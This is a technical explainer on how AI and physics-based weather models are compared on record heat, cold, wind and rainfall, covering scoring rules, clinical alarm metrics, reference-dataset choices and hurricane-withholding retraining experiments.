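GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES each predict a single value, with no probabilities to score. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, June 2026) proposes converting these values into probabilities by the same procedure for every model, then calculating the threshold-weighted CRPS. The paper calls the result the threshold-weighted potential CRPS.

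For each model, variable, lead time and grid point, isotonic distributional regression takes 702 forecasts from 2020 and their outcomes. It replaces each forecast value with a probability distribution made up of outcomes from that same set. It chooses the distributions with the lowest average CRPS, while ensuring that a higher forecast never produces a distribution shifted towards lower outcomes.

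For example, suppose a model predicts 28, 30, 32 and 34 °C on four days, and the outcomes are 29, 34, 33 and 40 °C. Recalibration turns the lowest forecast into a certain 29 °C. Of the middle two forecasts, the higher one had the lower outcome, so the procedure pools them, and each becomes an even chance of 33 or 34 °C. The highest forecast was six degrees too low, but it becomes a certain 40 °C, which matches the outcome perfectly.

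The procedure therefore removes the kind of muting that squared-error training causes. A model scores well if its hottest forecasts are for the hottest days, even if the temperatures it predicts are far too low. For monthly records, the researchers first subtract the record from both the forecast and the outcome, so that the threshold is zero in every case. By this measure, the AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, were more informative about extremes than HRES in most settings.

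This procedure measures only potential performance, because it is fitted to the same outcomes it is scored on. A real forecaster would have to learn the correction from earlier years. The recalibrated distributions can give probability only to outcomes that appear in the data used to fit them. If those data are part of the archive that defines the records, the recalibrated forecasts give every new record a probability of zero, and all the models receive the same score.

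Biegert and colleagues also fitted the procedure to 2018–2019 data and applied it to Pangu-Weather and HRES forecasts for 2020. The ranking of the two models mostly held at the 1st and 99th percentiles, but the gap between potential and achieved scores generally widened at more extreme thresholds. A good potential score is evidence that a model's output contains useful information about extremes, but people reading the original forecast may still have received no warning.

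Another option is a threshold-weighted squared error, which doesn't require converting forecasts to probabilities. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert and colleagues show that this score can penalise false alarms three times as heavily as misses. If the record is 40 °C, a forecast of 39 °C receives a penalty of 1 point when the outcome is 41 °C, while a forecast of 41 °C receives a penalty of 3 points when the outcome is 39 °C. This weighting is wrong for a warning service that is more concerned about misses.

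One study compared HRES with three AI models by scoring the same 2022 forecasts in three ways. HRES generally did best when only observed records counted, but it did not lead consistently on the potential score, and it did much worse than the AI models on threshold-weighted squared error at longer lead times. The study attributes these differences mainly to calibration, because the models were similarly good at telling extreme cases from others.

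### Measures for clinical alarms

A clinical model usually predicts a yes-or-no event, so the Brier score applies directly. Other common measures start from a count of right and wrong alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 patients deteriorate, and a hospital sets its software to raise an alarm above a certain risk:

| | Patient deteriorates | Patient does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
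| No alarm | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity*, the clinical name for recall, is 80 ÷ 100 = 80% here. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the event who trigger no alarm, 8,910 ÷ 9,900 = 90%. The *positive predictive value*, the clinical name for precision, is 80 ÷ 1,070 ≈ 7.5%, so staff would respond to about 13 alarms for each true one.

With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, there are far more false alarms than true ones because healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 99 to 1. Raising specificity to 99% would lift the positive predictive value to about 45%.

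Sensitivity has the same weakness as a weather score calculated only on record-breaking events. It leaves out everyone who stayed well, so software that sounds an alarm for every patient has a sensitivity of 100%. It also depends on what counts as a timely alarm. Unless researchers set a minimum warning time, an alarm two minutes before a cardiac arrest counts as much as one six hours before.

The positive predictive value has the opposite gap, since it leaves out the patients whom the software missed. A program that raises only one alarm a year scores 100% if that alarm is correct. The value also changes with the *prevalence*, the share of patients who have the event. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be 47% in a ward where 10% of patients deteriorate, but 89%, higher than in any ordinary ward, in a study that deliberately recruited equal numbers of patients with and without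 the event.

All these figures depend on the risk threshold at which the hospital sets the alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more events but causes more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, which is 100% minus specificity, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the event than to a random patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

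The AUROC is useful for comparing how well models rank patients, but a model with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. The model in the table has an AUROC of about 0.93 if the risk scores of the two groups follow normal curves of equal width, yet more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. The AUROC also averages over alarm thresholds that no hospital would choose, such as one that flags half of all patients. It depends only on the order of the risks, so dividing every risk by ten leaves it unchanged.

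The precision-recall curve, which the April study used for weather records, makes false alarms visible when events are rare because it compares them with true alarms instead of with the large number of healthy patients. For a model that guesses, the curve is flat at the prevalence, which is 1% in this example. An area under the curve of 0.20 would therefore be a large improvement on guessing here, but a poor result where 15% of patients have the event, so comparisons between hospitals with different prevalence can mislead. Like the ROC curve, the precision-recall curve uses only the model's ranking of patients.

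A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 8% of the patients given an 8% risk have the event. To check this, researchers group patients by predicted risk, as Tichy recommends for sales, and compare the average prediction in each group with the share of patients who had the event. Good calibration does not guarantee useful alarms. In this example, a model that gives every patient a risk of 1% is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot separate the 100 who deteriorate from the rest. Good calibration overall can also hide errors among the few patients at highest risk, for whom the alarm matters most.

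### The shortage of extreme cases

All these measures become uncertain when extreme cases are few. The table has 100 patients who deteriorated, so a sensitivity of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%. With 20 events among 2,000 patients, the interval would be about 58% to 92%, wide enough to include both a good alarm and a poor one. The AUROC would also be uncertain, because each of its 39,600 pairs of patients would include one of the same 20 people. Calibration at high risk has the same problem: if 15 of 30 high-risk patients have the event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between a third and two thirds.

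Global weather datasets contain far fewer extreme events than their size suggests. In the 2022 test in *Beyond the record*, 5,129 combinations of land cell and time broke a heat record. The study compares the margin of each record with the usual year-to-year variation in the hottest value for that month. Only 610 records beat the old one by more than this variation, 28 by more than twice as much and 4 by more than two and a half times as much. As in the April study, the number of independent events is even smaller.

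Weighting the score toward the tail does not make up for this. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the threshold-weighted CRPS ranked the extremist last (0.575) but barely separated the perfect forecast (0.018) from one that ignored all current information (0.019). In another experiment, they compared a true distribution with a false one, using samples expected to hold only five values in the tail. For very extreme thresholds, a test based on an ordinary score for the whole distribution detected the difference much more often than tests based on tail-weighted scores, because the ordinary score could also use the many cases outside the tail. This helps less when a model forecasts ordinary cases well and fails only in the extremes, because the failure then shows up only in the few extreme cases available for testing.

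## The same kind of records forecast by probabilistic AI models

If squared-error training caused the AI models in the April study to miss records, probabilistic models should not have the same problem, because they learn to predict a range of outcomes instead of the mean.

Two groups ran this test in October 2026, using forecasts for 2022. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based IFS ensemble on heat over land. *Beyond the record* compared four AI ensembles with the IFS ensemble on heat, cold and wind. Both papers are preprints, while the April study appeared in *Science Advances*.

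### Heat records over land

The two AI ensembles in the first comparison come from Google. GenCast, whose operational version is called WeatherGen, is a diffusion model. It refines random noise step by step into a plausible next state of the atmosphere, and starting from different noise produces another ensemble member. WeatherNext 2 creates its members by making random changes inside the network. Its developers trained it on the CRPS, the score for a whole forecast distribution.

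Wessel and colleagues used five-day forecasts starting at midnight Greenwich time for about 350,000 land cells on a grid of roughly 28 km. A temperature counted as a record if it exceeded every ERA5 value from 1979–2017 for the same cell, calendar month and hour of the day, so an exceptionally warm night could also be a heat record. They took the actual outcomes from HRES-fc0, the starting states of ECMWF's high-resolution forecast.

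| | Brier skill on heat records, three days ahead | Share of records above every member | Records observed ÷ records forecast, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble | 0% (the reference) | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| IFS ensemble, statistically corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

The ranges in the middle column cover lead times from 12 hours to five days. At worst, WeatherNext 2 had no member as warm as the outcome for about one in six records. For the IFS ensemble, the share was at least two in five.

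Even a perfect ensemble would miss some records in this way, because choosing record days picks out days when the weather ended up at the warm end of the forecast. WeatherNext 2 also had 64 members to the IFS ensemble's 50, so it was slightly more likely to include a very warm one. But the corrected IFS ensemble had only 51 members and missed as few records as WeatherNext 2, so ensemble size cannot be the main reason WeatherNext 2 missed fewer than the uncorrected IFS ensemble.

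The main reason is that the IFS ensemble was too narrow and too cool. In a reliable ensemble, the spread of the members matches the typical error of their average. The IFS ensemble's spread was 65–70% of that error at short lead times and about 88% at five days. Observed temperatures were higher than all its members' forecasts far more often than they were lower than all of them. As a result, the probabilities it gave for records added up to only about two thirds of the number that occurred.

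Both AI ensembles predicted nearly the right number of records. Their forecasts of severity were also reliable. When temperatures passed the old record, the observed values were spread almost evenly through the part of the forecast distribution above that record.

The AI advantage shrank with lead time. For the hottest 1% of temperatures, the two AI models' Brier skill fell from about 30% at 12 hours to 14–18% at five days. The advantage also varied by region. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had more than 30% skill in Asia, but only 9–12% on records in Australia and the southern extratropics, where WeatherGen barely improved on the IFS ensemble.

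Wessel and colleagues also looked at HRES, the single run that did well in the April study. On records, HRES was warmer than the IFS ensemble's average in more than 80% of cases. A random member of the ensemble would be warmer than the average only about half the time, on record days as on any other, so avoiding shrinkage towards the mean cannot by itself explain the HRES result.

HRES must therefore have differed systematically from the ensemble's members, possibly because of its grid. In 2022, HRES and HRES-fc0 had the same grid, which was finer than the ensemble's. ECMWF gave the ensemble the finer grid in 2023, so both October studies may have tested the AI models against a weaker physics-based ensemble than the one now in use.

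### Correcting the physics-based ensemble

Weather services usually correct an ensemble statistically before they issue a forecast. A common method is ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which learns from past forecasts how far the ensemble tends to be off and how much too narrow it is. Wessel and colleagues replaced the 50 members with a normal distribution, where

corrected mean = a + b × (ensemble mean) + seasonal term

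corrected variance = γ + δ × (ensemble variance).

They estimated the coefficients separately for each grid cell and lead time from forecasts for 2018 and 2019, then applied them to 2022.

A small correction to an ensemble's mean and spread can greatly change the forecast chance of a record. Suppose the local record is 39 °C and the ensemble has a mean of 36 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. A normal distribution with these values gives a 0.1% chance of a record. If past forecasts show that the mean should be 37 °C and the standard deviation 1.6 °C, the chance becomes 11%.

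The correction reduced the share of records that exceeded every ensemble member from about two fifths to 9–16%. Most of these misses therefore came from errors that two years of past forecasts were enough to correct. But the corrected probabilities were too high, adding up to about 1.4 times as many records as occurred. Wessel and colleagues suspect that a normal distribution has too heavy a tail for record temperatures. The corrected ensemble remained well behind both AI models on the Brier score, which penalises such false alarms.

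Developers first trained the AI models on ERA5 and then fine-tuned them on HRES-fc0, the dataset used to judge them, so the networks could learn its local temperatures. EMOS makes a similar correction to the physics-based ensemble, but with only a few coefficients per cell. Weather services use more elaborate corrections and blend several models, so the gap between AI and a finished physics-based forecast could be smaller than the gap in the table.

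### London in July 2022

On 19 July 2022, during the heatwave in which the United Kingdom first reached 40 °C, the midday temperature in London broke the 1979–2017 record. Four and a half days earlier, all the models gave similar forecasts. As the day approached, the IFS ensemble settled on temperatures that were too low, with all 50 members below the observed temperature in the forecasts issued 84, 36 and 12 hours ahead. The AI models, particularly WeatherGen, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

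The models performed differently on the same heatwave in other cities. All of them predicted the heat in Paris, but the AI models reached the right temperature sooner. In Brussels, the AI models at first predicted too much heat, though their later forecasts corrected this, while the IFS ensemble was too cool at every lead time shown, even after statistical correction.

### Thresholds beyond the old record

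A temperature 0.1 °C above the old record is only slightly outside past experience. *Beyond the record* therefore raised the threshold above the record in steps, each equal to the usual year-to-year variation in that month's highest temperature at that location. If the July record is 38 °C and the highest July temperature usually varies by 1.5 °C, two steps above the record is 41 °C.

The four AI ensembles were WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast that runs on a coarser grid. The comparison covered lead times from two to ten days, on a grid of 1.5 degrees, or about 170 km at the equator. ERA5 supplied both the records, from 1979–2021, and the outcomes in the main test.

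For temperature, every AI ensemble had a better threshold-weighted CRPS than the IFS ensemble when the threshold was the record itself. The improvement was 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold two days ahead, but fell to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold ten days ahead.

The AI ensembles' advantage for heat grew as the threshold rose. Two steps beyond the record, their scores were 55–62% better than the IFS ensemble's at two days and 26–46% better at ten days. If AI models lost their skill as soon as the weather left its historical range, one would expect the advantage to shrink instead.

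However, only 28 heat cases in 2022 were that far beyond the record, and some of them may have belonged to the same heatwave. The IFS ensemble also did unusually badly on these cases, with probabilities that added up to more than eight times the number that occurred. Another model could therefore improve on its score simply by predicting fewer of them.

This differs sharply from the finding by Wessel and colleagues that the IFS ensemble predicted too few records. The two studies used different thresholds, grids and reference data. *Beyond the record* acknowledges that some of the AI advantage, particularly its growth at higher thresholds, may reflect a difference in typical temperatures between the IFS and ERA5. The IFS ensemble would then look worse partly because the thresholds came from ERA5, which three of the AI models had learned to reproduce.

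Wind was harder for the AI models. In two-day forecasts at the record threshold, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS ensemble's threshold-weighted score by 16–19%, but GenCast-mini's was 29% worse. Only ArchesWeatherGen kept its advantage at every lead time and every threshold up to two steps beyond the record. In ten-day forecasts at two steps beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 predicted more than five times as many cases as occurred, and its Brier score was 21% worse than the IFS ensemble's.

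Average skill was a poor guide to these results. Two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast had an ordinary CRPS for wind almost 20% worse than the IFS ensemble's, even though they scored better at the record threshold. This is the reverse of the usual concern about AI forecasts, which is that they do well on average but poorly in the tail.

### Gains on days without a record

*Beyond the record* also calculated how much of each improvement came from cases in which a record was broken. In two-day forecasts of heat at the record threshold, WeatherNext 2 scored 20.8% better than the IFS ensemble, but about 99% of that gain came from cases in which no record was broken. In the record-breaking cases, its loss was almost the same as the IFS ensemble's.

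Cases without a record dominate because records occur in only about one in a thousand cases here. Avoiding false alarms is useful, since a city that opens cooling centres unnecessarily may respond less readily next time. But having fewer false alarms does not give people a better warning when a record is coming. In the record cases alone, the ordinary CRPS was 3% worse for WeatherNext 2 than for the IFS ensemble, although scoring only those cases favours models that predict extremes too often.

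For the other three AI ensembles, cases without a record accounted for only 54–58% of the gain, and the rest came from better forecasts of the records themselves. At two steps beyond the record, ArchesWeatherGen, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini all had a larger loss than the IFS ensemble on the 28 cases where the event occurred, but having fewer false alarms more than offset this. U-Cast had a slightly smaller loss than the IFS ensemble on those cases.

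Cold records give stronger evidence that AI models can forecast the extremes themselves. For the 203 cases at the same distance beyond the record, all four AI ensembles made better two-day forecasts than the IFS ensemble. WeatherNext 2 had an average loss of 0.38 °C, compared with 0.74 °C for the IFS ensemble.

ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast forecast wind better than the IFS ensemble two days ahead across all days, but on days when a wind record was set, their ordinary CRPS was 31% and 27% worse than the ensemble's, respectively.

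### Two datasets that disagree about records

In the 2022 data used by Wessel and colleagues, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and HRES-fc0 contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Many of the others were on similar days in nearby grid cells.

On the coarser grid used in *Beyond the record*, HRES-fc0 had 3,514 heat records over land, compared with 5,129 in ERA5. The limits again come from ERA5, because no comparably long history of HRES-fc0 exists. Over tropical land, each month's highest temperatures are lower in HRES-fc0 than in ERA5. The March 2022 heatwave in India and Pakistan is therefore clear in ERA5 but weak in HRES-fc0 when both are compared with ERA5's records.

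The ranking of the models also depends on the dataset used to judge their forecasts. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead of HRES-fc0, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 lost most of their advantage. For heat records, they still had better Brier scores than the IFS ensemble in forecasts for midday, three and a half days ahead, but worse scores in forecasts for midnight, three days ahead. The AI models had given high probabilities to records that appeared only in HRES-fc0, and these forecasts counted as false alarms against ERA5.

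Across all temperatures, an EMOS correction fitted to ERA5 outperformed both AI models. This suggests that much of the difference between the systems comes from how closely each has been adjusted to local temperatures in one dataset. That would also explain why the AI models lost most of their advantage in mountainous areas, where HRES-fc0 differs from ERA5 because of its finer grid.

An older GenCast, trained only on ERA5, had the opposite result in 2020. It clearly beat the IFS ensemble when scored against ERA5 but was the worst of all the models when scored against HRES-fc0. *Beyond the record* found a similar pattern. In two-day forecasts scored against HRES-fc0, the three AI ensembles trained only on ERA5 had an overall temperature CRPS 43–61% worse than the IFS ensemble's, while WeatherNext 2, which also learned from HRES-fc0, was 31% better. The three also generally lost their advantage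 at the heat-record threshold, but most regained it further beyond the record.

In *Beyond the record*, WeatherNext 2 forecast heat records better than the IFS ensemble when scored against ERA5, even though it was fine-tuned on HRES-fc0. This does not fit the idea that AI models do better only against the dataset they were tuned to. The coarser grid may have helped by averaging out the differences over mountains, and nearly all the gain came from avoiding false alarms.

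### A check against weather stations

Wessel and colleagues also compared the forecasts with a third standard, measurements from 5,778 weather stations in HadISD, a quality-controlled archive. They defined records from each station's own history and matched each station to the forecast for the nearest land cell within 30 km.

WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the IFS ensemble's at three days and 19% better at three and a half days. WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better. Both AI models therefore outperformed the ensemble on a dataset they had not trained on directly. At three days, though, WeatherNext 2's gain was less than half the 24% it achieved when scored against HRES-fc0.

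About half of the station records were still above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the IFS ensemble. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because a forecast for a whole grid cell cannot reproduce every local peak. The station measurements are also not fully independent of ERA5 and HRES-fc0, because ECMWF uses them to produce both.

Wessel and colleagues also treated the disagreement between ERA5 and HRES-fc0 as random error and adjusted the Brier score for it. With this adjustment, the AI models scored better whichever dataset served as the truth. But the adjusted score is no longer proper, and many of the disagreements are systematic differences over mountains and coasts rather than random errors. The station results are therefore stronger evidence.

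### The April test with one reference

*Beyond the record* ran a test similar to the April study's on the 2020 forecasts, but calculated every model's error against both ERA5 and HRES-fc0 instead of pairing each model with its own reference. It used a coarser grid and records from 1979–2019, so it is not an exact replication. The table gives the RMSE two days ahead, in °C, for the same set of heat records in ERA5:

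| | Error against ERA5 | Error against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

All three AI models beat HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES beats all three when scored against HRES-fc0. The April study's design is equivalent to comparing HRES in the right-hand column with the AI models in the left-hand column, and HRES wins that comparison easily, with 0.87 against 1.42 or more. The choice of reference therefore matters more here than the differences between the AI models. Cold records show the same reversal.

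The reversal also appears across all land temperatures in 2020. GraphCast had a lower RMSE than HRES against ERA5 (0.98 °C versus 1.60 °C) but a higher one against HRES-fc0 (1.36 °C versus 0.96 °C). A model can therefore have larger errors on records simply because its errors against that dataset are larger overall.

The new test also weakens one of the April study's best checks, which kept only cases where both HRES and an AI model had predicted a record. For heat records that both HRES and GraphCast had predicted, GraphCast had the lower error when measured against ERA5 (1.07 °C, versus 1.31 °C for HRES), but HRES had the lower error when measured against HRES-fc0 (0.90 °C, versus 1.09 °C for GraphCast). However, the new test used the version of GraphCast that starts from ERA5, whereas the April check used the operational version. HRES also beat the operational AI models in the April study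 when all were measured against HRES-fc0 alone, so a mismatch between training data and reference may not explain everything.

Wind is the exception, with HRES having the lowest error on observed wind records regardless of which dataset was used to select the records or to measure the errors. At a lead time of two days, with ERA5 used for both, its RMSE was 1.35 m/s, compared with 1.50–1.60 m/s for the AI models. This may be a real weakness of the AI models, but the forecaster's dilemma applies here too. When the researchers chose cases in which both HRES and an AI model had predicted a wind record, the AI models had lower errors against ERA5.

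### Less information or different calibration?

Two papers ask whether deterministic AI forecasts contain less information about extremes than HRES or only express it in values that are too mild.

In a preprint of June 2026, Biegert and colleagues recalibrated each model's 2020 forecasts before scoring them. Judged against ERA5, GraphCast scored better than HRES on monthly records of temperature, wind speed, air pressure and rainfall, for every type of record and lead time. Its advantage on rainfall records was especially large at short lead times.

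Only about a third of the grid points had any monthly heat record in 2020, and those averaged about three records among 702 forecasts. With so few records at each grid point, the recalibration can match some of them closely by chance. This benefits all the models, so it affects their absolute scores more clearly than their ranking.

Biegert and colleagues returned to the question in a workshop paper of October 2026, with Zhang, the April study's lead author, among the co-authors. They compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather and with Aurora, another AI model. All four started from ECMWF's analysis, and the researchers judged them against it. Across lead times from one to ten days in 2022, the forecasts of heat records had these results:

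| | Records missed | Predicted records that did not occur | Records predicted ÷ records observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES caught more records than the AI models, but nearly two thirds of those it predicted never happened. Aurora missed almost three quarters of the records, but most of those it predicted did happen. An evaluation that includes only observed records counts the misses but not the false alarms.

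The AI models underpredicted wind records even more. Aurora predicted only 15% as many wind records as occurred and missed 90% of the actual ones. HRES predicted about the right number but missed 62%, so many of the records it predicted were in the wrong place or at the wrong time.

The researchers found that the models differ mainly in calibration by splitting the threshold-weighted squared error into two parts. One part measures how well the forecasts distinguish extreme cases from others. The other measures calibration, or how far the predicted values are from the average outcome that follows them. Pangu-Weather was consistently the weakest at distinguishing extreme cases, and HRES became much worse calibrated than the AI models at longer lead times.

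The second part is biased against HRES because it rewards forecasts of the conditional mean. A single physical run would fail it even if the physics were perfect. The finding that the models distinguish extremes about equally well is therefore more informative than HRES's poor calibration.

Under the recalibrated score, HRES did best at short lead times in the October paper, while GraphCast did best at every lead time in the June preprint. The October paper used ECMWF's analysis as the reference, and its authors acknowledge that this slightly favours HRES. But the June preprint's results were broadly similar against ECMWF's analysis and ERA5, so the different grids, years and regions may matter as well. HRES may contain more information about records in the first few days, but neither paper shows that the AI models contain less overall.

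The October paper concludes that HRES's advantage on records seems to hold only when the scoring is limited to records that occurred. That narrows the April conclusion considerably, but HRES also did better on the April study's precision-recall curves, which count false alarms.

### What remains of the April conclusion

The October evidence does not show that the deterministic models are reliable enough to use as warning systems. People who relied on GraphCast's raw temperatures in 2022 would have missed 70% of heat records. Recalibrating the forecasts might catch some of the missed records.

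Probabilistic AI models do not seem to have similar trouble with heat and cold records, at least compared with the IFS ensemble of 2022, contrary to the broader expectation. For heat, the station results make it unlikely that their advantage comes only from the reference used. It remains doubtful whether the finding holds for wind, and neither October study tested rainfall. Each study covers a single year, so a few large heatwaves may have influenced the results.

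These tests give only indirect evidence of whether AI models can extrapolate. The version of WeatherNext 2 used in *Beyond the record* was trained on data up to 2021. If Wessel and colleagues used the same version, some of the records in their study were no hotter than weather in its training data for the same place, because their limits cover only the years up to 2017. *Beyond the record* avoids this by including every year up to 2021 in its limits. Even so, a temperature that is new for one place in one month may be common elsewhere in the training data.

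The larger losses of three AI ensembles on the 28 most extreme heat cases could reflect either a weakness in extrapolation or bad luck in one or two heatwaves. To test whether a model can predict events unlike any in its training data, researchers have to control that data. Wessel and colleagues suggest removing extreme events from it, retraining the model and testing it on the events left out.

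## Hurricanes withheld from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), a group led from the University of Chicago, had already run an experiment of this kind with hurricanes. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, they removed the strongest storms from an AI weather model's training data, retrained the model from scratch, and tested it on storms stronger than any tropical storm left in the data.

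Lin and Emanuel introduced the term *gray swan* to climate science for extreme events that are physically possible but absent from the historical record. For an AI model, that record is its training data. Removing a known hurricane and comparable storms from the data therefore makes the hurricane a gray swan for the model, and researchers can still check the forecast against what happened.

Comparing finished models cannot isolate the effect of missing training examples. GraphCast and HRES differ in design, inputs and grid, and any of these could explain why one forecasts a record-breaking event better. Researchers also rarely know whether the training data included a similar event in another part of the world. If they train the same network twice and change only the data, a consistent difference between the forecasts must come from that change.

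### Five training sets

The model was FourCastNet, which is deterministic, like GraphCast, and predicts 20 atmospheric variables six hours ahead. *FourCastNet* (2022), the paper that introduced it, reports that the model predicted the rapid deepening of Hurricane Michael, a category 5 storm from outside its training years. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet because its training code was public and it takes much less computing to train than newer models.

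The study measured the strength of a tropical cyclone (the general name for hurricanes and typhoons) by the sea-level air pressure at its centre. Normal pressure is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa), and lower pressure means a stronger storm. Meteorologists rank cyclones by wind speed, from category 1 to 5. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics corresponds roughly to category 3 or higher. The study counted a storm as category 5 if its pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours.

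| Version | Data removed from 1979–2015 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Normal performance |
| noTC | Every time with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data | Missing strong storms |
| Rand | The same amount at random, but no strong tropical cyclones | Control for the smaller data set |
| noWP | Times with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical western Pacific | Strong storms missing from one ocean |
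| noNA | Times with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic | Strong storms missing from one ocean |

Each training sample is a snapshot of the whole globe, so deleting a typhoon also deletes that day's weather in Europe. Strong cyclones are also seasonal, so noTC lost more data in some months than in others. Rand matches noTC in size and seasonal balance.

The researchers trained each version five times from different random starting values, so that no result would depend on one lucky or unlucky network. Each of the 25 networks took about a week to train on four specialised chips.

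### Forecasts of category 5 storms

The test covered 20 category 5 storms from 2018–2023. For each storm, each version made 255 forecasts by running its five networks from 51 slightly different starting states of the atmosphere.

Hurricane Lee was one of these storms. In September 2023 its winds increased by about 140 km/h in a day, and its pressure in ERA5 fell to about 960 hPa, according to a *SIAM News* article by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues. Full and Rand predicted the rapid strengthening about a day late, but almost all their forecasts reached category 5. In every noTC forecast, the storm weakened at first and then slowly recovered, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

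The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecasts began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, noTC had some skill for the first day. Its storms then almost stopped strengthening and barely got below 980 hPa. When the forecasts began a day after the storm reached that pressure, and it was already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, noTC predicted that it would weaken. None of noTC's forecasts reached the observed minimum pressure. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

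Sun and colleagues found little difference between the versions on ordinary measures, so a weather service that compared only those scores would have had no reason to reject noTC. Full, Rand and noTC had similar errors in forecasting weather globally and in the tropics. They also forecast category 1 and 2 storms about equally well, and noTC predicted the paths of the strongest storms about as well as Full did.

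### What the experiment rules out

By elimination, noTC did so much worse than Full because its training data lacked strong tropical cyclones. All the versions had the same training objective, so a pull towards the conditional mean cannot explain the difference. Nor can a built-in ceiling on storm intensity, because the same network design produced category 5 storms when its training data contained them. The comparison with Rand rules out the smaller quantity of data as the cause.

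Full and Rand also forecast the storms as somewhat too weak. Both had comparable storms in their training data, so the training objective may well have contributed.

The training data for noTC still contained many mid-latitude storms with pressures below 988 hPa, but the network could not use them as a substitute for hurricanes because the two kinds of storm work differently. A hurricane draws its energy from heat released by condensing water vapour, and its strongest winds blow close to the centre. A mid-latitude storm draws its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and its winds can be weak even when its pressure is very low.

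Another possible explanation is that noTC had failed to learn the physics of hurricanes. Above the lowest layer of air, the inward push of the pressure difference in a hurricane roughly balances two outward effects of its rotating winds:

g × (dZ/dr) = V²/r + fV.

Here V is the wind speed around the centre, r is the distance from the centre, Z is the height at which the air reaches a given pressure, g is gravity and f represents the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 satisfied this balance. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts of both noTC and Full violated it by similar amounts. Full could forecast category 5 storms without getting the balance right, so adding the equation to noTC's training would probably not have been enough to fix noTC.

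The deletion may also have taught noTC, falsely, that tropical storms stop strengthening at about 988 hPa. To keep strong storms out of the training targets, the researchers also removed the two snapshots before each one. The remaining storms just above 988 hPa were therefore those that did not fall below it in the next 12 hours. A natural archive has a gap like this only around the few strongest storms on record. Comparing the five training sets cannot separate this effect from a simple lack of strong examples, so noTC may fail more abruptly than a model trained on a natural archive would when forecasting storms stronger than any in it.

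### Strong storms missing from one ocean

The noWP and noNA networks did much better. Each predicted strengthening for every category 5 storm in the ocean whose strong cyclones were missing from its training data, and in many cases the predicted pressure fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, noWP performed about as well as Full.

Sun and colleagues were surprised because the inputs indirectly reveal location, so the network could have learned separate rules for each ocean. Instead, it seems to have applied what it learned from Atlantic hurricanes and other cyclones to Pacific typhoons. The researchers later called this transfer of a pattern between regions *translocation*. Extrapolation, by contrast, means predicting a strength that no storm of that kind has in the training data, in any region.

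Neither version completely matched Full, possibly because each had fewer strong storms to learn from. About 51% of the samples deleted from noTC came from the western Pacific and only about 9% from the North Atlantic, so noNA kept most of the strong-storm examples.

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) also points out that a local record may have precedents elsewhere in the training data. Forecasting such a record well is therefore weak evidence that a model can extrapolate. Many AI models scale each variable by its global average and spread, so a temperature that is extreme for Vancouver may be an ordinary input to the model.

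### The Dubai rainfall of April 2024

The same group then looked for translocation in newer models. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports that Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain on 16 April 2024, about as much as it normally gets in a year and a half. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100 km square around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for that area in the models' training data was 33 mm.

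*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined how GraphCast, FuXi and AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, forecast the storm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS predicted a peak above 50 mm, and GraphCast predicted more than 40 mm eight days ahead. FuXi got the timing and place right, but its five-day forecast peaked at only about 25 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well, though the study did not compare it with the AI models.

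The wind and humidity around Dubai were each high but not unprecedented. Together, they carried more moisture northwards than at any time in the local training data. But the data included many storms of the same type, with as much moisture and rain, elsewhere between 20°N and 50°N.

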